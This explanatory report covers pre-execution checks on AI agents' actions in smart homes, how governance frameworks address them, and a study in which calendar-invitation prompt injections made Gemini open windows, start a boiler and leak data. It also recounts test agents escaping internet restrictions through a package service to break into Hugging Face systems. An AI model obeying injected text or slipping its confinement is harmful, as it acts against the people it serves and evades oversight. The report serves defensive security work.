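# Checking AI agents' actions before they execute on phones, wearables and smart-home devices

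## How an agent's proposed action becomes a real one

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose a series of actions and carry them out through tools, apps or devices. People run agents on phones, watches, glasses and the home systems that control lights, heating and locks. Their actions are everyday ones, such as sending a message, paying for a taxi or opening a door, and most take effect within seconds.

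A programmer sets the steps of an ordinary app in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent's model instead chooses the actions, their order and their number during the task, and that the same agent can take a different route each time it is given the same task. The paper calls the ordered record of those steps the execution path. Because this path can vary, there is no single one to inspect before release. Much therefore depends on the short interval between the agent choosing an action and the action taking effect, which most governance frameworks leave out.

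### From a message to an open door

Suppose a household has connected an agent to its messages, calendar and front-door lock, and told the agent to let in expected guests. The household then gets a text that Sam is outside.

In the observing step, the agent's software adds the text to the model's context, the running document of instructions, history and data from which the model produces its next output. The model then writes a plan to look for Sam in the calendar, unlock the door and reply. Next it writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in effect "unlock, front door". This request is a proposed action, which is still only text and has not moved the bolt. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, reads the request and passes it to the smart-home service, which sends a command to the lock to turn its motor. The lock reports its new state, the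 harness adds the report to the context, and the loop begins again, perhaps with a message telling Sam to come in.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, divide the same loop into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and add controls to it: input filters, plan verification, permission gates on actions, and diagnostics on results. Many agents have no such gate before the action. Fatmi (2026), who proposes a design for one in *Faramesh*, observes that current agent software tends to treat proposing and executing as one step, on the assumption that whatever the model proposes may run. A gate need not add much delay. Fatmi's prototype, running on a single workstation, decided in about 2 milliseconds at the median and within 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Those checks used written rules; consulting a second language model or a person takes longer.

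According to Google's help page in spring 2026, its Gemini assistant could not unlock a door for users. Instead, the Gemini mobile app opens or links to the Google Home app, where the person operates the lock.

### Five places to intercept it

A designer could put a check at any of five points between Sam's text and the bolt turning. These points differ in how much information is available and in how easily an action can bypass the check.

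| Where the check sits | What it has to go on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's instructions | The whole context: Sam's text, the calendar, the household's wishes | Nothing forces the model to comply |
| The agent's own code | The tool, its arguments and the session so far | It often runs alongside the software it is meant to restrain |
| The tool call, at a gateway between agent and tools | The request: unlock, front door | Actions can take a route that avoids the gateway |
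| The operating system | Which program opens which file or network connection | It has no record of the reason |
| The app or the lock | An unlock command, perhaps with a code | It has no record of Sam or the text |

The check in the second row is weaker than it looks. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), many current agents keep the model, the agent's core, its tools, its memory and its file access in one trust domain, so nothing separates the check from what it checks. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent that can write code could use it to bypass its own guardrails.

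Positions further down the table are harder to evade but provide less information to judge by. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compared these positions for agents on ordinary computers and found that the operating-system kernel, its innermost layer, can cover the most routes but provides the least meaningful information about each action. For example, a command to unlock a door for Sam and a command to unlock it for a burglar may reach the kernel as the same bytes going to the same server. A gateway can read the full request but covers few routes. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes joining the two levels. An upper layer judges the purpose of the action and lists the permitted low-level operations, and the kernel then restricts the tool to that list. The kernel can enforce a bad list just as strictly, so the upper layer still has to judge the purpose correctly.

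The last check can take place on the device itself, such as a door lock. Matter is a common standard for smart-home devices, and *DoorLockInterface.Base*, from the software implementation matter.js, documents an unlock command that can include a code. A setting on the lock determines whether remote commands must include it. If they must, the lock blocks any remote command without the code, and this check runs outside the agent. But if the household has stored the code with the agent so that guests can come in unattended, a forged message will open the lock just as a genuine one would.

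### Why an instruction cannot prevent an action

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Never unlock the door for anyone who is not in the calendar." A language model generates its output from everything in its context, so the instruction makes it less likely to request a forbidden action. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the instruction does no more than that, because no mechanism blocks the action if the model requests it anyway.

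The odds also depend on the rest of the context, some of which outsiders can write. Prompt injection is text in a message, web page or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, the text from "Sam" might include a claim that the owner has approved entry for all visitors today. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, attributes this weakness to the fact that language models receive trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of tokens that doesn't separate them. Database software had a similar problem with hostile input, which developers solved by passing commands and data separately. With language models, developers have tried marking the untrusted text, but persistent attackers have kept getting past the markers. The model can't solve the problem by reading more carefully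 either, because nothing in the content of a claim to authority shows whether the claim is genuine. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) makes this point about an agent's stored memory.

The risk has already appeared in a commercial product. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, which Microsoft has patched. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

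Having the agent ignore all instructions in incoming messages would break the task, since the household wants it to act on what Sam writes. Better-trained models resist injection more often, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that such defences can cut successful attacks substantially, but it objects to relying on them alone.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has an older method for controlling untrusted programs, called a reference monitor. A panel recommended it to the US Air Force, which in 1972 wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who might write programs to attack it (Anderson, 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*). The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a grid, with users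 and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in each cell.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny.
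- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

The report applied these tests to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it failed the second requirement because it suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, even on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would fail the third requirement, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

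In an agent, the language model takes the place of the untrusted program. The monitor becomes a mediator, a component outside the model that every proposed action must pass through, and the list becomes the mediator's policy, the rules or scores it uses to judge actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this arrangement whether a bad action comes from an attacker, a mistake or a model with its own aims. The paper also describes a case in which the second requirement failed. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. The agents used that service to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

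Two things carry over less well from 1972. The cells of Anderson's grid change slowly, whereas the household's agent may unlock the door for Sam this afternoon and for nobody tonight, and somebody has to turn that wish into a rule. A designer could have a second language model make the judgement, but then the mediator can be fooled by much the same tricks as the agent, and nobody can analyse it completely. The other difficulty is that a perfect mediator still enforces only what it has. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor with a mathematically verified core, concedes that it cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy, and that a compromised directory can feed it a wrong address which it will then correctly approve. (Some kinds of rule are beyond any monitor even in principle, a limit that matters most for rules about sequences of actions.)

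### Watching and stopping

Runtime monitoring means observing an agent's actions as they happen, while runtime enforcement means intercepting each proposed action and deciding whether it may execute. Products often offer monitoring under a name that suggests enforcement. Fatmi stresses that a record made after an effect cannot prevent it, though a log entry showing that the door opened at 14:02 will help an investigator.

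Checks after an action are still useful, and some designs check both before and after. In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026), one layer either executes each proposed action or blocks it and sends the model an explanation, while another examines the results for problems such as the agent repeating a failed command. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested checks before and during execution in simulated trials of agents that control robots. Their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before execution, and rival designs with a check at that point did about as well. The results differed more when conditions changed partway through an action that had already passed the check. The agent carried on unsafely every time without supervision, but in only 22.2% of cases with monitoring during execution. Such monitoring matters much more for a robot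 vacuum or an oven than for a lock, whose action is over almost as soon as it begins.

Unlocking a door is hard to undo, because relocking it does not remove a stranger who has already come in. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect afterwards, as with payments and sent messages. *Kairos* (2026) distinguishes changes to the agent's own files from effects on outside parties. The system can hold file changes in a staging area and discard them, but an action that affects someone else becomes irreversible as soon as the system sends it. Before that point, a mediator can hold the action. If the mediator then refuses it, it has to tell the agent, which may otherwise act as though the door were unlocked and text a visitor to come in.

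### Verdicts and errors

The mediator's decision, or verdict, can be to allow the action, warn, ask the user, restrict the action or stop it. For the door, a warning might be a notification on the owner's phone as the lock opens. A restriction might replace a plain unlock with the timed version that matter.js also documents, which relocks the door afterwards. Designs vary in how many verdicts they offer. Fatmi has three (permit, defer, deny) and also blocks the action if the policy is missing or the mediator fails, which engineers call failing closed. Failing closed is the obvious choice for a payment, but it is harder to accept for a door lock because it could keep a paramedic outside.

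A mediator can block or interrupt a harmless action (a false restriction), which leaves the real Sam standing in the rain, or let a harmful one through (a missed action). According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only approve or reject actions cannot avoid both errors, because whether an action is authorised often depends on where information came from, which the monitor can only estimate, and on what the user wanted, which nobody wrote down in full. Stricter rules reduce missed actions but increase false restrictions.

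Even a low rate of false restrictions produces many interruptions, because nearly every action an agent proposes is harmless. Suppose a household's agent proposes 200 actions a day, and one action a month is harmful. A mediator that wrongly interrupts 2% of the harmless actions will produce about 120 false alarms a month and at most one true one. Asking the user instead of blocking the action makes each error less serious, but the user still has to answer those 120 unnecessary questions. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with that kind of workload may do little more than approve whatever they are shown. A low rate of missed harmful actions is therefore not enough to show that a mediator works well, since one that stopped every action would also miss none.

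### The check and the action must refer to the same moment

A mediator's verdict can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the action executes. For example, the doorbell camera shows Sam, Sam's visit is on the calendar, and the mediator prompts the owner for approval. The owner taps "yes" forty seconds later, but by then Sam has gone back to the car for a bag and somebody else is on the step.

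An agent may check something, such as a file, that then changes before the agent uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study it in agents built on language models, using 66 realistic tasks. They combined three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, watching the checked item for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between check and use. Together, these reduced the share of executed runs containing the flaw only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that follow-up work on ten open-source browser agents found the flaw common and exploitable, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. An agent that taps through a phone app is exposed in the same way if a different button moves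 to the spot it is about to tap.

A stricter remedy makes each permission valid only in the circumstances in which the mediator granted it. In Fatmi's design, each permission records the exact action, the policy version and a digital fingerprint of the system's state at the time of the decision. The component that executes actions rejects the permission if any of these no longer match. In the prototype's tests, none of 50,000 attempts to use an outdated permission succeeded. However, the fingerprint covers only the state that the designer feeds into it, which by default doesn't include the person on the doorstep. For a door, the designer would also have to make the owner's approval expire quickly and check the camera again just before the bolt moves.

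## What governance frameworks check, and when

The AI governance frameworks people usually cite are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the European Union's AI Act. None of them requires a check on each action of an ordinary household agent before it executes. Their duties fall mostly on organisations, at release, at scheduled reviews or after something has gone wrong. The AI Act's strictest duties do not yet apply.

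### Two voluntary frameworks

NIST's voluntary framework, published in January 2023, is for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI. It sorts the work into four functions. Under Govern, the organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it describes the system's purpose, setting and possible harms. Under Measure, it tests for those harms. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them, including whether to release the system.

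The framework also calls for monitoring systems after release, and for a way to deactivate a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use. The developer of a door-unlocking agent could meet these requirements by compiling weekly statistics on mistaken unlocks and keeping the ability to switch the service off remotely, but neither measure would stop an individual mistaken unlock before it happened.

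ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the requirements. The organisation must carry out risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals, and must repeat the risk assessment when something significant changes. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

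The standard's annex of controls covers monitoring of running systems and calls for event logs at least while a system is in use. But the certificate applies to the organisation, so a company could hold one even if its agent opened a door to a stranger, as long as the company had sound procedures for finding and correcting the fault.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Four of its articles bear most directly on agents' actions.

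| Article | What it requires | Of whom | At what moment | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | A risk management system: identify risks, test, adopt measures | Providers of high-risk systems | Testing before sale, then regular review over the system's lifetime | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 12 | Automatic recording of events | Providers of high-risk systems | Built in before sale; records accumulate during use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
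| 14 | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system | Providers of high-risk systems, with some measures left to deployers | Built in before sale; oversight during use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers of AI that interacts directly with people | By the first interaction | August 2026 |

The first three duties were due to start in August 2026, and Kaptein and colleagues were still planning around that date in March of that year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 9, 12 and 14. It also exempts models already on sale by the relevant date, including units sold later,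 until their design changes significantly. A high-risk lock that reached the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale unchanged without meeting these duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a check on actions. A person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it with a stop button or something similar, but the system does not have to wait for their approval. The exception is remote identification by face or other biometric features, where the deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators required confirmation of individual decisions here because they thought a single mistake was serious enough to justify it.

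### Whether a household's agent is high-risk

The postponed duties will apply to systems that Article 6 classifies as high-risk, either because they are tied to regulated products or because they have a use listed as sensitive.

The product route has two conditions. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment before sale. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission expects most AI in smart-home appliances to fail the first condition, because a fault in a smart washing machine or television causes inconvenience rather than danger. The omnibus added a similar rule to the Act, under which AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

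A footnote in the draft lists smart door locks among the home products whose AI might meet the first condition, depending on the design and its foreseeable use, particularly around children and vulnerable users. But the locks may not meet the second condition. Wireless locks generally fall under the EU's rules for radio equipment, and according to the draft, manufacturers may assess the safety of such equipment themselves. Under the omnibus, an outside assessment does not count if it is required only because of another risk, such as radio interference. On this reading, most agents that unlock doors would stay outside the high-risk duties.

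The draft does not count purely financial loss or reputational harm as endangering people or property. Paying the wrong person, or sending a private photo to an employer, therefore does not make an agent high-risk by the product route.

The other route covers uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Letting in a guest is not a listed use, but a general-purpose phone agent could still be classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests they are allowed. Two identical phone agents could therefore have different legal status because their providers describe them differently, a difference that has little to do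 with how either agent handles a request to unlock a door.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied to consumer agents since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026), agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a household's agent texts someone, that person should be able to tell that a machine wrote the message and for whom. The agent should also disclose itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as the point of authorisation. That is the right moment to check an action, but Article 50 requires only disclosure. Even that duty does not cover a command from the agent to a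 smart lock, because the guidelines exclude calls between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. Complying with Article 50 therefore does not prevent an agent from unlocking the door for a burglar.

### The gap between reviews

The governance frameworks judge an agent system at a few separate points, such as release or an annual audit. They do not supply a procedure for checking each action the agent proposes, before it executes, against the current state of the device and its surroundings. When an agent proposes to unlock a front door, that state might include who is at home, whether the alarm is on and what the agent has just read.

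Unlocking the door at 3 p.m., when the calendar shows a visit from Sam, is the same action as unlocking it at 3 a.m. while the family is abroad. Only the circumstances differ, so a release test of the afternoon case gives little evidence of how the agent will behave at night. An agent that proposes 200 actions a day would propose 73,000 between annual audits.

Starting from the standards, Koch (2026) also argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful controls at the moment it acts. However, Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards, not a clause-by-clause reading, and says that statements about what the standards omit fall short of formal proof.

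Companies have this gap too, but they also have staff who could close it. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, proposes that a company's security team set the limits on its agents, that platform engineers build the mechanism and that application teams connect their agents to it. The article reports that most companies have not done this and can record what an AI system did but cannot interrupt it. A household has no such teams, and nobody there will read the event logs unless something has already gone wrong. They may not read them even then.

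The law does not assign anyone to these roles either. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to build in the means of oversight and the deployer to assign trained people with the authority to use them. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 confirm that a family using an agent for purely personal purposes has no deployer duties. It would be odd to impose such duties on a family, but without them only the provider's duties apply at home.

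A home agent's physical actions are also harder to undo than an overwritten record, which a company can often restore from a backup. The agent may run all night, while the people who could stop it are asleep. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that before companies enforce a new rule, they run it in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked and test it against a sample of past activity. Hardly any family will do that, so workable checks for a home agent will have to come from its maker, already tested and switched on.

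### What the frameworks' defenders can reply

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system and stop it, but this only partly answers the critics. A stop button is little use against an action as quick as unlocking a door unless the system pauses and asks first. Article 14 permits a provider to build in that pause but, outside the biometric case, does not specify one. And if the reading of Article 6 above is right, Article 14 won't apply to most home agents.

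Koch describes the ISO and NIST documents as technology-agnostic by design, which would explain why they leave the mechanism for checking actions open. One good reason for this is that NIST wrote its framework before agents that operate phones and homes were common, and a detailed software rule from 2022 would probably fit today's agents badly. Another is that the same document has to serve hospitals, banks and thermostat makers, which need different checks. On this view, the general framework sets the aim and leaves the method to more specific standards.

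Much of the method this reply depends on is not yet available. The EU said it postponed the high-risk duties because the standards meant to give providers technical solutions were late. NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Koch dates to February 2026. Until such work produces specific requirements, each maker decides for itself whether its agent has a mediator and what the mediator checks.

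An organisation can also adopt runtime controls to comply with a governance framework. In the design Kaptein and colleagues propose for the AI Act, a policy engine prevents an agent from starting if it lacks documentation or its definition has changed without approval, then scores every proposed step for the risk of a violation. They offer this as a form of the lifecycle risk management in Article 9. For Article 12, the engine logs each action with its verdict and the version of the policy in force, so that an investigator can see why the action went ahead. For Article 14, it pauses selected actions and shows a person the relevant history before requesting a decision.

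The mapping shows that the frameworks and runtime controls are compatible. It does not show that the frameworks require the controls, and the design has its own unfinished part. A score of 0.7 should mean that an action has a 70% chance of breaking a rule, but in the authors' implementation the scores only rank how serious a concern is, because nobody has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to calibrate them. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that a company could send every action to a human reviewer and satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. (How well people do when a phone asks them to approve an action is a separate question, which the case of Gemini on Android takes up.)

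### Turning a norm into a rule

Plenty of worthwhile duties would make bad runtime rules. Koch's paper, from April 2026, offers a method for sorting them. The designer starts from an aim in a standard or policy and rewrites it as a specific control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

Here is how a rule for the front door might fill them in.

| Part | Meaning | For the front door |
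| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Who is acting | The household's agent |
| *x* | The kind of action | Unlock |
| *r* | What the control protects | The front door and the people behind it |
| φ | The condition | An owner confirmed this unlock within the last 30 seconds |
| δ | The decision | Allow if the condition holds; otherwise ask the owner |
| ε | The evidence to keep | A log entry with the request, the confirmation and the times |
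| *o* | Who is accountable for the control | Probably the maker of the agent |

For the last row, a company can easily name a department, but a home is harder because the family chooses the settings, one firm makes the agent and another may make the lock.

The designer then decides whether the control belongs at runtime. According to Koch, it is a strong candidate only if it passes four tests:

1. The event is visible before execution.
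2. The rule is determinate enough for a machine to apply.
3. The intervention is tolerable in practice.
4. Review afterwards would come too late.

Controls that fail these tests are handled elsewhere, such as in the system's design, a periodic audit or a decision by a person. For every control, the designer must also name the evidence it will produce and the person who answers for it. Koch applies the method to an agent that buys supplies for a company. A rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval does well on the tests, because the amount is known before the order goes out. Requiring the agent to rank suppliers fairly does badly, since deciding what is fair takes open-ended judgement. The tests are rules of thumb that Koch derives from earlier work on enforceable security policies and from known failures of guardrails. The paper does not try them on a working system.

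### Confirming an unlock, and treating people fairly

The rule "confirm before unlocking" passes all four tests. The request reaches a mediator before the bolt moves. The rule is determinate, because a recent confirmation from the owner either exists or does not. It is this simple because the owner, rather than the mediator, judges whether the visitor is really Sam. The interruption is tolerable for most households, which unlock the front door a few times a day, though the same rule for every light switch would be unbearable. Reviewing the action afterwards would be too late, because the visitor would already be inside.

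A machine can enforce a rule that passes, but the rule may not suit every home. Someone who cannot easily reach a phone, or who relies on a carer arriving at fixed times, may need a different condition in the φ row, such as a schedule agreed in advance.

A duty to treat users fairly is hard to check one action at a time. Suppose two parents, a teenager and a live-in grandmother share an agent, and over several weeks it tends to carry out the parents' heating requests and put off the grandmother's. Each decision could look reasonable when the agent makes it, because the unfairness is only visible in the pattern. The rule also doesn't settle what the agent should do in each case. Equal treatment cannot mean identical treatment, because the parents may have good reason to stop the teenager from setting the bedroom to 28 degrees, and the grandmother may need more warmth than anyone else. If a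 mediator stopped every temperature change to weigh everyone's interests, the family would soon turn it off. Review afterwards works fairly well. The grandmother will have had a cold month, but someone can then look through the requests, see whose the agent declined and change the settings.

A designer could turn part of the duty into a rule that a machine can enforce, such as "any adult may raise the heating to 21 degrees". That would help the grandmother, but Koch warns about controls that reduce a broad aim to a misleading rule. An agent could follow this rule perfectly and still ignore her requests about everything else.

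### Why periodic review is still necessary

The argument shows that a mechanism is missing between the proposal and the action, but it is not a reason to drop the reviews. Fairness in the example above depends on a review, as does any other duty that concerns patterns over weeks or months.

A runtime check also depends on earlier design decisions. Koch points out that filtering actions usually cannot make an agent safe if its designers gave it access to far more tools than it needs. If a home agent needs only the calendar, the messages and one lock, the simplest protection against a mistaken payment is to give it no means of paying. A review before release is a sensible time to question which tools the agent can use.

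The mediator also needs review, because it will enforce a mistaken rule just as strictly as a correct one. Someone has to compare a long series of its verdicts with what happened at the door to find the mistake.

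## The calendar invitations that operated a smart home

In early 2025, three researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in somebody's home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes the tests, which the researchers ran on their own accounts and devices.

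The invitation's title contained a prompt injection. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the calendar, and the title entered its context along with the ordinary appointments. Later in the same conversation, Gemini sent a command to Google Home, which controls the household's devices. In separate demonstrations, Gemini opened the apartment's windows, started the boiler and switched the lights, none of which the user had requested.

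The sender needed only the victim's email address and an invitation that reached the calendar, not a password or access to Google's systems. Google Calendar users can choose to see invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those they have responded to by email. The stricter settings help against strangers, but Nassi and colleagues point out that the attacker may be a former friend whom the calendar already treats as a known sender.

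Three of the 14 scenarios in the paper involve home devices. In others, Gemini deleted a calendar event, started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, or sent the subject of an email to an outside server. The researchers took one scenario, planting false information in the assistant's long-term memory, from another researcher's earlier work. They demonstrated the attacks on a product in public use but did not report success rates, so the results don't show how reliably the attacks worked.

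### How the researchers rated the risk

The researchers scored each scenario for impact and likelihood, using a method they adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. For impact, they rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four ratings as the impact score. Opening the windows was "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy, because somebody could photograph the occupants, so its overall impact was critical. Starting the boiler or switching the lights had a moderate impact.

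The researchers calculated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Here are the scores for opening the windows, for the product as they found it and for an assistant with a set of defences they propose.

| Factor | As found | With the proposed defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
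| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level AI skills) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work inside) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (months) |
| Action needed from the user | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 2.5, "very likely" | 1.17, "unlikely" |

A grid of impact against likelihood then gives the risk. Four scenarios came out as critical: opening the windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, and a version of the email attack that spreads itself to the victim's contacts. Two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. Nassi and colleagues put the share rated high or above at 73%, although these counts give 10 out of 14, or 71%. (Counting the video attack twice, because it worked through both an invitation and an email, would give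 73%.)

The share does not depend much on the exact likelihood scores. If each attack had been one point harder on one factor, the same ten scenarios would still have rated high or above. The impact ratings are easier to dispute. Switching on a lamp rates "high" only because the method counts even a negligible effect on the user's physical surroundings as moderate harm to safety.

The researchers estimated that the proposed defences would reduce every risk to between very low and medium, with the risk involving the windows at medium. They assumed an assistant with five defences: separate contexts for its components, fixed rules for screening inputs and outputs, a comparison of its behaviour with and without outside data, limits on chaining tools together, and confirmation of actions that follow outside data. They based the estimate on reasoning about what an attacker would need to get past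 all five, not on a test of the changes Google made.

The average of 1.17 is just below the 1.2 cut-off for "unlikely". If an attacker could prepare in under a month instead of several, the average would rise to 1.33 and the risk for the windows would go back to high.

### Google's layers

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. Google had deployed fixes by the time they presented the work in August at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025).

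In a post on its security blog that June, Google described training its Gemini 2.5 models on adversarial examples and adding five layers around them:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other content, and filter that content out.
- Extra instructions placed around the content remind the model to keep to the user's task.
- A filter removes suspicious links and does not display images from outside addresses.
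- A confirmation framework makes Gemini ask the user before certain actions.
- Notifications tell the user when a defence has stopped something.

Nassi and colleagues say that these protections were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

Confirmation is the most important layer for a boiler or a window. The classifiers have to recognise an attack from its wording, and the reminders are only instructions in a prompt. A confirmation can stop the action even if both fail, provided that ordinary software enforces it and the model cannot skip it. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the events it found and waits for approval. In a statement printed in the researchers' paper, Google says it extended explicit approval to potentially risky operations involving a user's Workspace data (such as email and calendar entries),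 interactions between apps, or control of devices. The invitation attack on the windows involved all three.

Google says it reran the researchers' prompts and many variations in internal tests, and that these confirmed the defences were robust. It gives no figures for how many variations got through or how often Gemini interrupted harmless requests. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical" in the same statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

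A question about opening the windows would stand out in a conversation about meetings, and an attentive user would probably refuse. An injected action that resembles the user's request would be harder to spot, such as one extra appointment in the list of Saturday events to delete. (How carefully people read such requests is a matter for the case of Gemini on Android.)

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but they left it out of their risk estimate because it relies on the user to stop the attack. Confirmation relies on the user too, but it is safer when the user is looking elsewhere, because the windows stay closed until the user approves. With a countdown, the windows open unless the user cancels in time.

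### Why a scope check would not have helped

An agent's scope is the set of apps, devices and operations it is authorised to use. Opening the windows and starting the boiler were within Gemini's scope. According to Google's help page, connecting Google Home gives Gemini permission to control the same homes and devices as the user's account, including any that the household adds later.

Google had already limited what Gemini could do in the home before the attack. In November 2024, *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) quoted Google's warning that Gemini could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. Gemini could control lights, climate and window coverings. The exclusions may be why the demonstrations do not include unlocking a front door.

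For devices within its scope, this kind of check compares each command with a list of permitted commands. "Turn on the boiler" is on the list whether the request comes from the owner or from a stranger's calendar invitation. To tell the two apart, a mediator needs information about where the request came from, which the command does not contain.

Two of the defences that Nassi and colleagues propose try to supply it. One requires confirmation when an action follows the reading of outside data. The other simulates the session without the outside data and, if the assistant would have behaved differently, asks the user. Without the invitation, Gemini would have listed the day's meetings and left the boiler alone, so the difference would have exposed the attack.

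Both defences would also interrupt a household that wants its agent to unlock the door when Sam texts. A mediator can detect that outside data caused the action, but that alone does not show whether the household wanted it to. The owner would have to approve every guest or write a rule in advance about whose messages may open the door.

Restricting what an agent can control also limits the damage, because an injection cannot make the agent start a boiler it has no access to. Nassi and colleagues advise users to turn off any functions they do not need. They do not rely on users doing so, since most people are not security experts and may not know what they have permitted.

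### What Google and Amazon require for locks, doors and alarms

Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires makers who want a product certified for Google's voice assistant to ask for a PIN before the product unlocks a lock, disarms an alarm, turns a camera on or off, or opens a door, garage, gate or window. Makers of lights don't have to include any such check.

The device maker's service enforces the rule. When Google Assistant sends an unlock command, the service returns an error indicating that it needs a PIN. The assistant asks the user for the PIN and resends the command with it, and the service acts only if the PIN is correct. Makers can accept a simple "yes" for less sensitive actions, but Google recommends against this for security devices. Anyone within range of the speaker can say yes, but approving an action with a PIN requires knowing a secret. An injected message cannot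 supply the PIN unless the agent already has it.

The rule for windows may be newer than the attack on the apartment, which would explain why it didn't stop the attack. The rule also depends on the device type the maker registers, so a motor that opens a window but is registered as a blind or an ordinary switch would not need a PIN.

The Gemini mobile app is more restricted than the older assistant. According to Google's help page, the app cannot complete any action on a security device that requires a PIN, and its home controls are for convenience only.

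That restriction has inconvenienced some customers. Nuki, which makes smart locks, tells them that Google Home no longer supports locking or unlocking by voice because of the switch to Gemini and its limitation on PINs. Customers have lost voice locking too, although locking a door is rarely dangerous. In a thread on Google's support forum, *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a support representative suggests making the older Google Assistant the default on a Pixel Watch again. People who switch assistants to avoid the restriction also lose its protection. One user replies that they have already switched on both their watch and their phone.

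Google offers other ways to open the door without the agent. According to Google's instructions for managing locks, its Home app can save a lock's passcode so that the owner can unlock the door with one tap. Google has also introduced digital keys in Google Wallet, which let Android users open compatible doors hands-free or by tapping the phone. These options suit an owner coming home with full hands, but they do not let an agent admit Sam while the owner is busy.

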